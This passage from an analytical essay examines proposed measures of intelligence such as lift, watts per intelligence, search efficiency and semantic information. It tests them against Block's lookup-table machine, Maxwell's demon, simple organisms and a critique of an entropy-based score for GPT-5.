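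Block had already considered a version of this proposal and thought that anyone who adopted it had conceded his argument. He aimed to show that no purely behavioural definition works, and a definition that restricts how a machine stores its answers is no longer purely behavioural.

Shieber replies that a conversation can still reveal whether a machine meets the extra condition. He starts with the machine's general capacity. If it can answer at most half of all possible questions properly, the probability that it properly answers more than three quarters of *k* randomly chosen questions is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The guarantee is weaker in practice because real judges don't choose questions at random from everything they could ask.

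The physical limits then ensure compactness. If no table that fits in the universe can cover a minute of conversation, a machine that can handle any minute of conversation must be doing something other than looking up complete conversations. Many other explanations of a long pass remain possible. So Block's argument succeeds against the Turing test as a definition of intelligence but only slightly weakens it as evidence.

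Compactness also doesn't guarantee intelligence. Block imagines a computer that works out a person's next words by calculating the motion of every particle in the person's body. It needs no table, because it solves the same equations over and over, but he thinks it is arguably not intelligent. He makes similar claims about machines that simulate a person's neurons or psychology. These cases are much less convincing than the table, because the machines would reproduce much of what happens when the person thinks. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that the claim about simulating a person's psychology went too far.

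Requiring compactness could also exclude people. Human methods may only postpone the explosion in storage or search long enough to get through ordinary life. If the definition allows postponement, Block says, some version of his machine may qualify too.

### Equal conversations, equal lift

Path-based accounts instead measure how probable the same conversation would be under a baseline. Suppose a judge asks five questions, and the trajectory is the full transcript. The baseline is a crude text generator that has a 1 in 100 chance of answering each question sensibly, whatever it said before. The baseline probability of five sensible answers is then δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

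| System | P (five sensible answers) | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Crude text generator | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |
| Aunt Bertha | 1 | about 10 billion |
| Lookup-table machine | 1 | about 10 billion |

Changing the target doesn't help to distinguish the machine from Aunt Bertha. If the table contains all the replies that she might give at each point, and the machine chooses among them with the same probabilities as she would, every transcript is exactly as likely with the machine as with her. Since Chattopadhyay's realised lift depends only on the probability of the target with and without the system, the two get the same lift for every target and every baseline. They also have the same KL divergence from the baseline and the same average optimisation power.

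The complete table still works when a judge changes the subject, unlike a ramp, which fails when someone moves the hatch. The change of subject is just another input, and the table has an entry for it. Block extends the argument to robots by supposing that their sensors have limited resolution, as a digital camera does. A robot can then receive only finitely many sequences of images in an hour, and an enormous table could contain a suitable movement for each.

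Real lookup tables are incomplete, so varying the conditions, for example by moving the walls of a maze, is still a very good way to identify them. But the measure can't detect a difference in how two systems work if that difference never affects what they do.

The idea that high lift requires a good internal simulation doesn't help distinguish understanding from a lookup table. The table lists the sensible conversations, so it identifies the whole valid set and has a fidelity of 1, as Chattopadhyay's theorems use the term, without simulating itself.

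### Recording what happens inside

Chattopadhyay lets the analyst choose the level of description, so one possible repair is to include internal events in the trajectory. Aunt Bertha's trajectory would then contain patterns of brain activity and the machine's would contain a search through its memory, so their distributions would no longer be the same.

But this alone doesn't give Aunt Bertha a higher lift. If "valid" still means "five sensible answers", an analyst who adds up the probabilities of all the ways to produce them gets the same total for both systems. To separate them, the analyst has to make the internal process part of the target, for example by counting only answers that a system worked out. The lookup-table machine never works out an answer, so its P is 0 and its lift is −1.

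If the crude text generator never works anything out either, δ is also 0, and the lift is undefined for every system. The analyst could choose a different baseline, such as a computer running a randomly chosen program, which might very occasionally reason its way to an answer. But the rule for what counts as "working out" already separates the thinker from the table, and the probabilities only add a number to that distinction.

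The repair also threatens Chattopadhyay's aim of finding a "substrate-independent operation", one that doesn't depend on what a system is made of. A neuron firing and a transistor switching are different events, so comparing a brain with a computer requires describing both in common terms, such as "retrieves a stored answer" or "combines two facts". These terms can apply to any material, so the claim of substrate independence might survive. But it would then depend on a theory of which processes count as thinking. Block was unable to supply such a theory, and one modelled too closely on human brains would exclude his Martians.

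### Charging for memory and energy

The alternative is to leave the trajectories unchanged and penalise systems for the resources they use. Chattopadhyay's scores for gas-sorting machines leave out resource use, so they are an obvious place to add a penalty.

Penalising energy used during the conversation might favour the table. The tree version only has to follow one path through its memory to answer a judge. At Shieber's rate, five minutes of conversation contains 5,000 bits, so about 5,000 two-way choices would pick out the right path. That is far less computation than a human brain does in five minutes, if we ignore the difficulty of sending signals across such a huge store.

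The resource count therefore has to include the memory itself, or the work of preparing it. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature dissipates at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Clearing 10¹⁵⁰⁵ bits of used memory to make room for the table would take about 10¹⁴⁸⁴ joules, far more energy than the observable universe contains. Aunt Bertha would do better than the table under almost any count that includes the memory or its preparation.

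For realistic systems, the result depends on the rate at which the analyst subtracts points for memory, and the definition of lift does not determine the right rate. Suppose one system has an L (the base-10 logarithm of lift plus one) of 6 and uses a billion bits of memory, while another has an L of 5 and uses a million. If the analyst subtracts one point per billion bits, the scores are 5 and 4.999, nearly a tie. If the rate is twice as high, the scores are 4 and 4.998, so the smaller system scores clearly higher.

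Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, shows what happens when energy is combined with a behavioural score. Perrier starts from Legg and Hutter's measure, replaces its infinite collection of environments with a finite list of tasks, and defines

watts per intelligence = power used ÷ Σ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ is the system's performance on task *i*, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the weight for that task's difficulty. Lower values are better. If two systems both have a weighted score of 0.8, and one uses 20 watts while the other uses 400, their values are 25 and 500. A lookup table for the same tasks that scored 0.8 on two watts would have a value of 2.5 and beat them both.

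Perrier's measure is meant to compare efficiency, and it does so well enough. In one of his examples, the same trained network is moved from an ordinary processor to a graphics chip, then to a brain-inspired chip. Its answers stay the same, but he expects each move to reduce the energy it needs. That comparison is useful for choosing hardware, but as a definition of intelligence, the measure would make a program more intelligent whenever someone moved it to a more efficient computer.

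To derive a minimum energy requirement, Perrier also assumes that a system's intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations it performs, such as overwriting memory. He reasons that planning involves merging possible histories and discarding information, but says it is unclear how generally this holds. The assumption doesn't distinguish thinking from looking things up, because a table that got good results with few such operations would count as having a high yield per operation.

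Bits and joules apply to both brains and computers, so a score that penalises resource use can compare them in common units. However, two systems performing the same computation can get different scores because they are made of different materials. Penalising only the length of the shortest program that produces the same behaviour would avoid this, but the table and Aunt Bertha would then get the same penalty, since they behave identically. Penalising the length of the program each one actually uses would distinguish them, but the analyst would have to choose a programming language in which to measure it.

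### A rule learner and a memoriser

Djordjevic defines intelligence as an adaptive system's capacity, with limited resources, to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves its prediction, control and robustness in a range of environments. He doesn't require a system to model itself, although he thinks self-modelling makes intelligence more powerful.

Besides useful information and the efficiency of acquiring it, he reports *adaptive reach*, the average chance of success over a chosen range of environments. His formula for useful information is

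Cᵤ = MI(M; Z | H)

where M is the system's internal state, Z is the set of future conditions that matter to it, and H is its raw history of observations. Information that H already provides doesn't count. A trained system that has stopped learning has an efficiency of zero, but it can still have plenty of useful information and a wide reach.

His eight-episode toy experiment also includes a small lookup table. In the experiment, one agent learned the clue that mattered and another memorised an irrelevant detail. The clue and the detail are each one random bit. The rule learner stores only the clue, while the memoriser stores the right action for all four combinations of clue and detail.

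| | Rule learner | Memoriser |
|---|---|---|
| Information stored | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Useful information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Accuracy in training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy dissipated, in Landauer units | 16 | 24 |
| Adaptive reach | 1.00 | 0.54 |

A Landauer unit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Dividing useful information by energy in these units gives 1/16 for the rule learner and 1/24 for the memoriser, so the rule learner is 50 per cent more efficient. Djordjevic calculates the energy, rather than measuring it, by assuming that the rule learner erases two bits per episode and the memoriser three, then multiplying by eight.

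Both agents hold one bit of useful information, the quantity at the centre of the definition, so it doesn't distinguish them. The memoriser does store one more bit in total, and its assumed energy use includes the energy for lookups. The clearest difference is in adaptive reach, which Djordjevic estimated over 1,000 environments with between one and four irrelevant bits. Adaptive reach is a behavioural measure that counts how often an agent succeeds when conditions vary, much as Legg and Hutter's measure does.

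The memoriser does worse in new environments because its table is too small for them. A table with 32 entries would cover every combination of one relevant bit and four irrelevant ones, and a memoriser that had it would also have a reach of 1.00. Each further irrelevant bit doubles the table. With 100 of them, the memoriser would need about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries, while the rule learner would still need to store only one bit. The example illustrates both Block's argument that a complete table can't be told apart from the rule learner by its behaviour, and Shieber's reply that completing the table soon becomes impossible as it grows.

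### The same picture from different networks

Real systems can have the same outputs but very different internals. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared small neural networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and bred new ones from them over many generations. The researchers trained the others by gradient descent, the standard method, to produce the same pictures.

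Because every neuron in such a network also has a value at each point, the researchers could display each neuron as a picture. The bred networks largely built their images from orderly, reusable parts, while the trained networks built the same images from fragments that had little to do with what the picture showed. Changing one connection in the bred skull network could alter a recognisable feature, such as how far the mouth was open, whereas similar changes in the trained one tended to distort the image.

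These networks show that the equal-lift problem can arise with ordinary software, although they aren't lookup tables and needn't be considered intelligent. If the target is "draws this skull", both networks always hit it and have the same lift. Their success rates are also the same, so a behavioural test of the finished picture wouldn't distinguish them either.

The difference shows up when someone alters the networks. An analyst could change one connection at random and measure how often the network still produces a recognisable face. Suppose the bred network did so 60 per cent of the time and the trained one 10 per cent, against a baseline of 1 in 1,000 for a network with random connections. Their lifts would be 599 and 99. The analyst records only the pictures, so does not have to decide which internal events count as understanding.

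A similar test might distinguish Block's machine from Aunt Bertha. Changing one entry in the table alters a single reply in a single conversation, while changing one of Aunt Bertha's beliefs could alter what she says on many subjects. But a fair comparison would require deciding how large a change to a brain corresponds to changing one table entry.

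## What do the accounts say about matter, machines and living things?

Most of the examples so far have been robots, lookup tables and household objects. Chattopadhyay wants a single scale that also covers gases, cells and people. These are some of his scores, with an expert human writer for comparison:

| System | Where the figure comes from | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed gas | Behaves exactly like the baseline | 0 |
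| Fixed controller | Assumed to make its target 2 to 100 times as likely | 1 to 99 |
| Repeated controller | Assumed to double its chances 7 to 10 times | 127 to 1,023 |
| Demon sorting 100 gas molecules | Formula for the speeds of molecules | 70 to 2.4 billion |
| Expert human writer | Estimated numbers of sentences | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Demon reducing entropy by 10⁻¹⁹ J/K | Fluctuation theorem | about 10³¹⁴⁶ |
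| Demon sorting 1 mm³ of air | Formula for the speeds of molecules | a number with at least 450 trillion digits |

He says the examples calibrate the measure and don't classify systems. Even so, an expert writer in the examples scores far below two imaginary machines that follow a one-line rule.

### Gases, crystals and hurricanes

An undisturbed gas has a lift of 0 by definition, because its own behaviour is the baseline. P and P₀ are the same distribution, so no target can be more probable under one than under the other.

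The answer changes if the baseline leaves the matter out. Very clean water can stay liquid well below its freezing point. Suppose a tube of this cold water has a 1 in 10,000 chance of freezing in the next minute, but always freezes if someone drops in a small ice crystal. If the baseline is the tube without the crystal, the crystal's lift is 9,999, about a hundred times the highest score for a fixed controller. Or suppose a 15-metre wave passes a buoy on one in 100,000 days without a hurricane nearby and on half of the days with one. The hurricane's lift is 49,999. Both outcomes are physically possible, which is all that validity requires of a physical system.

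Chattopadhyay could reply that crystals and storms are passive, so they belong in the baseline, and only agents should be left out of it. But the analyst would then have to separate agents from everything else before measuring anything, and a measure of intelligence ought to help make that distinction. The choice of baseline could also reduce a person's score to 0. If the baseline is an ordinary day at an office, including the clerk who works there, the clerk's presence doesn't change the probability of any outcome.

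Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't give matter a score of zero either, since even a rock receives reward in environments where the reward doesn't depend on what the agent does. We could subtract the rock's score from every other agent's score, but that would add a baseline to the measure.

### Thermostats

The scores for controllers are assumed rather than measured. Seven doublings give a lift of 2⁷ − 1, or 127, and ten give 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, but a real controller could achieve more than ten doublings.

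Suppose someone checks the temperature of a room once an hour. If the heater switches on and off at random, the room has a 50% chance of being comfortable at each check, assuming for simplicity that the checks are independent. A thermostat keeps the room comfortable at every check. For the target "comfortable at every check", the thermostat's lift is 1,023 after ten hours, about 17 million after a day, and 5.6 × 10¹⁴ after 49 hours, which is higher than the expert writer's.

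The thermostat is no more intelligent after running all weekend. Chattopadhyay's correction for the length of a text suggests dividing the logarithm of the lift by the number of checks, so that the thermostat gets one bit per check however long it runs. But comparing it with a writer would require deciding how many characters of prose are equivalent to an hour of heating.

Behavioural accounts also differ about the thermostat. It succeeds at its task every time, but it would do badly on Legg and Hutter's measure because it can handle only one kind of environment. On Chollet's measure, it would score nothing for acquiring skills because it never acquires any.

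### Maxwell's demon

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a box of gas divided by a wall with a tiny door in it. A being that can see individual molecules, now known as Maxwell's demon, operates the door. It lets fast molecules through to the right and slow ones to the left, so the right side heats up and the left side cools down. An engine could run on the temperature difference, so the demon seems to get useful work out of a gas that started at a single temperature, without doing any work itself, which is impossible according to the second law of thermodynamics.

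The usual solution concerns the demon's memory. To operate the door, the demon has to record something about each molecule, so its memory eventually fills up and has to be erased. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit produces entropy of at least *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The physicist Charles Bennett argued in 1982 that this entropy offsets the entropy reduction the demon achieves by sorting molecules.

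Chattopadhyay works out the lift of a demon that reduces the entropy of a gas by 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin. Dividing this by *k* gives

10⁻¹⁹ / (1.38 × 10⁻²³) ≈ 7,243

By the fluctuation theorem, an undisturbed gas is e⁷²⁴³ times as likely to gain that much entropy as to lose it. If the probability of the gain is close to 1, the probability of the loss is about e⁻⁷²⁴³, or 10⁻³¹⁴⁶, so a demon that always causes the loss has a lift of about 10³¹⁴⁶. Chattopadhyay describes this as a calculation of scale, not a full model of a particular gas.

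A tiny amount of gas is enough to get this score. Suppose the demon gathers all the molecules in the left half of the box instead of sorting them by speed. Without the demon, each molecule has an even chance of being there, so the probability that all N are there is 2⁻ᴺ. This is 10⁻³¹⁴⁶ when N is about 10,450. At room temperature and normal pressure, that many molecules fill a cube about 75 nanometres wide, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair.

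The demons' scores don't count the entropy produced by erasing their memories. In this example, the demon needs one bit per molecule to record which half the molecule is in. Erasing those 10,450 bits produces at least as much entropy as the demon removed, 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin. If Chattopadhyay used the net change in entropy, a perfect demon would therefore score 0, and a real one would score less. Under the second law, nothing else could score above 0 either.

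### Should a sorting rule outrank a person?

Chattopadhyay presents the demon as an ideal limit, a system with almost perfect knowledge and control of the gas. It has to perceive a great deal, since a cubic millimetre of air contains about 24 quadrillion molecules, but for each molecule it only has to follow the rule "open the door if it is fast".

The score depends mostly on how many molecules the rule applies to. Chattopadhyay considers 100 molecules of a gas like nitrogen at 300 kelvin, and varies the speed above which the demon selects them. With a threshold of 597 metres per second, 26 per cent of the molecules are fast enough, and the demon's L (the base-10 logarithm of lift plus one) is 9.4. Raising the threshold to 944 metres per second reduces the share to 1.9 per cent and L to 1.85. The more selective demon scores lower because it has fewer molecules to sort, although it needs at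 least as much skill. A demon that does the same thing in a cubic centimetre of air instead of a cubic millimetre has an L 1,000 times as large.

A bicycle pump can achieve a higher lift than any of these demons. Suppose it squeezes a tenth of a litre of air into half the space. The chance of the air gathering in one half of the cylinder by itself is 1 in 2ᴺ, where N is now about 2.4 × 10²¹. The pump's lift therefore has about 7 × 10²⁰ digits, compared with at most 2.3 × 10¹⁵ for the demon in a cubic millimetre of air. Chattopadhyay concludes that high lift "cannot be obtained from randomness or actuation alone", but the pump needs only someone to push the handle. His theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a system makes a rare valid trajectory more likely only if its simulation has identified it.

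David Gamez, a computer scientist at Middlesex University, makes a similar point about reward-based measures in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*. In his example, two agents work out the same plan for moving a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to carry it out. The strong agent gets the reward, yet Gamez considers the two equally intelligent. They could have equal potential lift if their simulations ignored their strength, but their realised lift would differ.

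The demon's high rank is good evidence that lift can't compare a demon with a writer. The demon's score comes from counting arrangements of molecules, and the writer's from counting sentences. If we described the writer's behaviour in terms of molecules too, the writer would outscore the demon just by pumping up a tyre. Lift may still be useful for comparing two demons that sort the same gas.

### A demon in the laboratory

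Physicists have built working devices similar to Maxwell's demon, known as information engines. In 2010 Shoichi Toyabe and colleagues in Japan used electric fields to create a microscopic staircase for a plastic bead in water. Water molecules knocked the bead about at random, usually down the stairs but sometimes up. Whenever the researchers saw that it had moved up, they changed the field to stop it from falling back. The bead gradually climbed, gaining about 28 per cent of the theoretical maximum energy for the information they had used.

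To calculate the lift, which is different from this efficiency, the experimenters would have to compare how often the bead climbs a certain number of steps with and without the feedback. An inefficient engine that ran for a long time could have a much higher lift than an efficient one that stopped early. Neither figure includes the energy used by the camera and the computer, which was far more than the bead gained.

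### How much faster than blind search?

Chattopadhyay lists microbial communities and immune systems among the things he wants to cover, but he doesn't score them, and he scores people only as writers. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, did put numbers on two simple organisms. Robert Chis-Ciure studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, and Michael Levin is a biologist at Tufts University. They measure intelligence by *search efficiency*:

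K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_agent is the average time or energy the organism needs to reach a goal, and τ_blind is the average that a random search with the same possible moves needs. A K of 0 means that the organism does no better than chance, and each extra point means that it needs a tenth as much time or energy to reach the goal.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's first organism is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which finds food by following a chemical trail. It has to travel about 100 micrometres, or ten times its own length. If it moved at random, it would take between 15,000 and 20,000 seconds, which is roughly the square of the distance divided by the rate at which it spreads out (30 to 40 square micrometres a minute). They estimate that the amoeba takes about 100 seconds, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

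The estimate of 100 seconds may be too low. They also say that the amoeba moves by extending a bulge of about three micrometres roughly every 15 seconds. If each bulge carries it three micrometres forwards, the journey takes about 500 seconds, and K falls to around 1.5. The amoeba would still be 30 to 40 times as fast as a random walk.

Their other example is a planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. When biologists put planarians in barium chloride solution, most of the worms' heads fell apart within three days. By day 37 the worms had grown new heads that could tolerate the barium. The activity of about 2,700 genes had changed. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right combination of ten of these genes, which could be chosen in about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 2 × 10²⁰ years.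 The worms took 37 days, so K is about 21.

They call this estimate conservative, partly because the blind search covers only the 2,700 genes that responded. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that the worm needs ten genes. By the same method, K would be about 3 if it needed three, 8.6 if five and nearly 44 if twenty. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If one combination in a billion worked, K would fall from 21 to 12. And the worm may not have searched at all, since genes that evolution has already linked could respond as a group.

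Search efficiency (K) is closely related to lift (L). Suppose that each attempt takes the same effort and has the same chance of success, which is δ for a blind searcher and P for the organism. They need 1/δ and 1/P attempts on average, so K is log₁₀(P/δ), which equals L. If we treat the two organisms' searches this way, L is about 2 for the amoeba and about 21 for the flatworm growing a head, compared with 14.7 for Chattopadhyay's expert writer producing a great sentence. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is only as good as its random baseline. Choosing a different set of possibilities can change the size of the search space by orders of magnitude, which raises or lowers K by a fixed amount.

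Their work is part of a wider dispute about whether organisms without brains can think. The philosopher Fred Adams argues that genuine cognition requires representations, which can be wrong about the world. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply with another experiment on planarians. A piece from the middle of a worm normally grows one head. Researchers used a drug to alter the voltage pattern across a worm's body, and the worm still looked normal, with one head. When they cut it, the middle piece grew two heads, and its descendants did the same when cut again. Chis-Ciure and Levin interpret the voltage pattern as a stored representation of the body the worm should build, because the pattern differed from the body the worm had. This is better evidence of something like a goal than a high K is, but it doesn't show that the cells chose the goal or could reason about it.

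### What a bird knows

The measures so far need an analyst to choose the goal. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) instead use the system's own survival. They define *semantic information* as the information about its surroundings that a system needs to continue existing. To find it, they imagine scrambling the correlations between the system and its surroundings.

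If someone swapped rocks between fields, the rocks would be no more likely to crumble within a year. If someone moved hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean, the hurricanes would be in much the same condition an hour later. But if someone moved birds that had hidden food for the winter to a strange forest, their memories would lead them to the wrong places, and more of them would die. The birds therefore have valuable information about their surroundings, while the rocks and hurricanes have very little. Unlike lift, this test can give a hurricane a low score without putting the hurricane in the baseline.

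Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculate the value of the information as

value = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

where V, the system's *viability*, is minus the entropy of its state at the end of the period. They use entropy because a system can't be very likely to be in one of a few living states if its entropy is high. Suppose we describe a bird after one winter as either alive, which counts as a single state, or in one of 1,024 equally likely states of decay. If 90 per cent of birds survive with their memories intact, the entropy is about 1.5 bits. If only 30 per cent survive in a strange forest, it is about 7.9 bits. The value of the information is the difference, 6.4 bits. It can also be negative, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

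The *amount* of semantic information is the least that the bird could know without reducing its viability. Suppose it remembers five bits, three identifying which of eight trees it used and two recording where it happened to sleep. The trees stand in pairs, and the bird can search both trees in a pair without reducing its viability. It then needs only the two bits that identify the pair, so two of its five bits are semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert would call this a semantic efficiency of 0.4.

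Low entropy is an imperfect measure of whether something is alive, since a bird frozen in a block of ice also has low entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow other measures of viability, but survival is still a narrow goal. A chess program's knowledge of openings doesn't help it stay in existence, so it doesn't count as semantic information. The analyst also has to choose the boundary of the system, the starting conditions and the timescale. A person's knowledge of how to avoid heart disease may have great value over 50 years but none over an hour.

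Their scrambling test could also provide a better baseline for lift. If an analyst gives the demon readings from a different box of gas, it opens the door at the wrong times and stops sorting, so its lift reflects what it knew. Swapping two identical bicycle pumps changes nothing, so their lift is 0. This baseline seems much closer to what people mean by intelligence, but the ramp that funnels robots towards a hatch would still score highly, because a ramp from another maze would point the wrong way.

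### Is natural selection intelligent?

Natural selection produces organisms that would be extremely improbable if their parts came together at random. In the earlier example of a structure with 20 parts, keeping each useful part raised the chance of finishing within ten rounds from about one in 100,000 to 98 per cent, a lift of about 100,000.

Natural selection can also cope with change. A population can adapt to a new climate if enough of its members survive, whereas a ramp becomes useless when someone moves the hatch. This makes natural selection a harder case for Chattopadhyay than the ramp, because he expects self-simulation to help in flexible settings, yet natural selection is flexible and simulates nothing. It counts as intelligent if intelligence requires only lift, but not if a system must also model itself.

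Selection's lack of foresight limits what it can achieve. If the 20 parts are useful only when all of them are present, selection does not favour keeping the first 19, so its lift is 0. An engineer who could foresee what the finished structure would do could keep every part from the start. Potential lift captures this difference because the engineer can compare futures that never happen.

Behavioural accounts also disagree about natural selection. It has solved a wide range of problems, from flight to photosynthesis, which counts in its favour if intelligence means succeeding in many environments. It does very badly on Chollet's definition because it learns from the deaths of vast numbers of organisms. It partly fits Yudkowsky's informal definition, efficient optimisation in many domains, because it covers many domains but isn't efficient.

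Describing what evolution does need not settle whether it is intelligent. *Search Without a Searcher* (2026), a personal essay, treats evolving populations and ant colonies as organised exploration with nobody in charge. Pezzulo and Levin argue in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) that evolution discovered a "scalable recipe for intelligence". That claim is about what evolution produces, and a process can produce intelligent things without being intelligent.

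### Tests for every species

Most researchers who study animal intelligence measure performance. Gamez doubts that any set of tests could compare all species fairly. Pigeons are very good at finding their way, for example, so a comparison with humans should arguably include navigation as well as arithmetic. Adding tests for each species' speciality would eventually produce an arbitrary collection. It is also hard to check whether an animal test measures intelligence. If a brilliant physicist does badly on an IQ test, we have reason to blame the test because the physicist's degrees and publications are separate evidence of intelligence, but we have no comparable record for an octopus.

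Measuring brains instead of behaviour has the same problem. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises the view that the "higher" parts of animals' brains are general-purpose computers that differ mainly in capacity. Researchers who hold this view compare the neocortex in mammals, the pallium in birds and the vertical lobes in octopuses by volume or number of neurons. This makes species easy to rank, but it assumes that they all have the same thing in different amounts.

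Pezzulo and Levin compare organisms by the goals they can pursue. They define intelligence as the ability to reach a fixed goal by variable means, a definition they attribute to the psychologist William James. In one of their examples, researchers moved a tadpole's eyes to its tail. The eyes connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, but the tadpole could still learn from what it saw. This is a behavioural test of flexibility, which isn't measured by how much a system raises the probability of a single target outcome.

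A system's *cognitive light cone* is the size of the largest goal it can pursue. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it, while a person may work to stabilise food prices over the next century. But systems that pursue goals over a larger area don't always plan further ahead. Pezzulo and Levin suggest that a honey bee can pursue goals over a fairly large area but only for a short time. There is no obvious way to rank a bee against an animal that plans further ahead over a smaller area.

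Gamez proposes to measure prediction instead, because any system that learns about an uncertain environment has to make some kind of prediction. He compares an agent's predictions with its own later internal states rather than with an outside description of the world. If a person, a dog and a simple robot are in the same room, the dog can't predict colours it doesn't see and the person can't predict most of the smells, so it seems fairer to judge each by what it can sense.

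For each prediction, Gamez calculates the *Hellinger distance* between the predicted probabilities, *p*, and the actual ones, *q*:

H = √[½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²]

H is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch, so a prediction scores 1 − H. Suppose a robot in a maze will certainly find a wall ahead. It scores 0.77 if it predicts a wall with probability 0.9, and 0.46 if it has no information and gives a probability of 0.5.

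Gamez adds up these scores over all the situations the agent can tell apart, then multiplies the total by a measure of how hard the predictions are to compress, so that easy environments count for less. He then combines the results from different environments, counting two nearly identical mazes as about one because a description of both is hardly longer than a description of either. He calls the final score crystallised intelligence and its rate of change fluid intelligence.

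In a preliminary experiment, a simulated agent explored mazes and predicted what its sensors would detect after each move. Gamez tracked both scores as the agent learned. This shows that the measure can be calculated for a small program, but nobody has yet used it to compare a pigeon with a person. Anyone who tried would have to decide which events in a brain count as internal states and which count as predictions.

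The measure gives some strange results. A program could create thousands of variables that each go up by one every second and predict them all perfectly. The adjustment for complexity gives each one very little credit, but the program would get that credit in every environment. Gamez suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little connection with the surroundings. He also notes that random guesses earn points, as the robot's 0.46 shows, and suggests subtracting the score for guessing. The robot that predicted a wall with probability 0.9 would then score 0.31, and a robot that guessed at random would score 0.

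## What happens when language models are scored this way?

Language models should be easier to score than pigeons or amoebas, because they can produce any number of samples and a computer can record every word. Chattopadhyay scores one, OpenAI's GPT-5, and gives it a lift of 6.25 × 10¹³, an eighth of the 5 × 10¹⁴ he gives an expert human writer. But nobody judged any sentences to get these figures, and the comparison is unsound.

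### Where the eighth comes from

Chattopadhyay's score for humans assumes that an expert who tries to write an outstanding sentence always succeeds. If experts succeeded only one time in 100, their lift would be 100 times lower, at 5 × 10¹². GPT-5's lift would also be 100 times lower, because he calculates it as a fraction of the human one.

That fraction comes from the *entropy rates* of the two kinds of prose. A text's entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next character, given the characters before it. He used 4,341 English books from Project Gutenberg and 197 long narratives that GPT-5 wrote. His program converted the texts to lower case and removed everything except the 26 letters and spaces. It then grouped strings that tend to be followed by the same characters, and averaged the uncertainty over the groups.

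| Source | Documents | Mean (bits per character) | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg | 4,341 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 197 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.08 |

When *n* is large, a source with an entropy rate of H bits per character puts almost all of its probability on about 2^(nH) strings of *n* characters. Chattopadhyay applies this to sentences of 100 characters and gets about 2⁷⁷ typical sentences for human prose and about 2⁷⁴ for GPT-5, an eighth as many. He takes this to mean that GPT-5 writes outstanding sentences an eighth as often as the expert.

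### Variety is not quality

The range of a writer's output doesn't determine its quality. Suppose a program types the same great sentence every time. It always hits the target, so its lift should be 5 × 10¹⁴, like the expert's. But its entropy rate is 0, so the formula implies that it hits the target only 2⁻⁷⁷ times as often as the expert, which gives a lift of almost exactly −1.

The formula errs in the other direction for random typing. If all 27 characters are equally likely, the entropy rate is log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits per character. The formula then implies that random typing produces outstanding sentences 2³⁹⁸ times as often as an expert who produces them every time, which would require a probability above 1. The same problem affects any source above 0.77 bits per character, including at least half of the Gutenberg books, whose median is 0.78.

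The human figures are also inconsistent. If an expert always writes one of ten million outstanding sentences, the uncertainty about which one it will be is at most log₂ 10,000,000, or about 23 bits. Over 100 characters, that is 0.23 bits per character, less than a third of the 0.77 that Chattopadhyay measured. The Gutenberg authors therefore can't be experts who always write one of those sentences, so the comparison combines a hypothetical writer's success rate with the entropy of real books.

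The gap of 0.03 bits is small compared with the differences between documents. A GPT-5 narrative one standard deviation above the GPT-5 average has 0.82 bits per character, which the formula converts into 32 times the expert's success rate. One a standard deviation below the average gets 1/2,048 of the expert's rate. With this many documents, the standard error of the gap between the averages is only about 0.006 bits, so the gap probably isn't due to chance. But Gutenberg's books have many authors and subjects, while all the GPT-5 texts came from one prompting procedure. A different prompt might well have moved the GPT-5 average by 0.03 bits.

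The result also depends on the sentence's length. At 200 characters, GPT-5 would succeed 1/64 as often as the expert, and at 1,000 characters, about one-billionth as often.

Chattopadhyay acknowledges several of these weaknesses. He says the raw lifts are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and a factor of eight is smaller than that. He notes that using the Gutenberg median would halve GPT-5's score. His formula also includes a correction, because 100 characters may be too short for the approximation and the range of typical text is only a proxy for how much of it is outstanding. He doesn't estimate this correction and sets it to zero in his published figure. Elsewhere he points out that entropy can rise while text becomes less coherent, which is the main objection to using it here.

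In a fairer comparison, experts and GPT-5 would each write thousands of sentences, and judges would rate them without knowing who wrote which. If both had the same target and baseline, the comparison would depend only on their success rates, as it did for steering programs in the same maze.

### A reference model and a checker

Chattopadhyay also proposes a much sounder way to score text. The baseline is a real text generator, such as a smaller language model, and a checker identifies which outputs are valid. The checker can be a set of tests for code or a program that verifies proofs for mathematics. For ordinary prose, he suggests training a classifier on valid text and on invalid or deliberately corrupted text.

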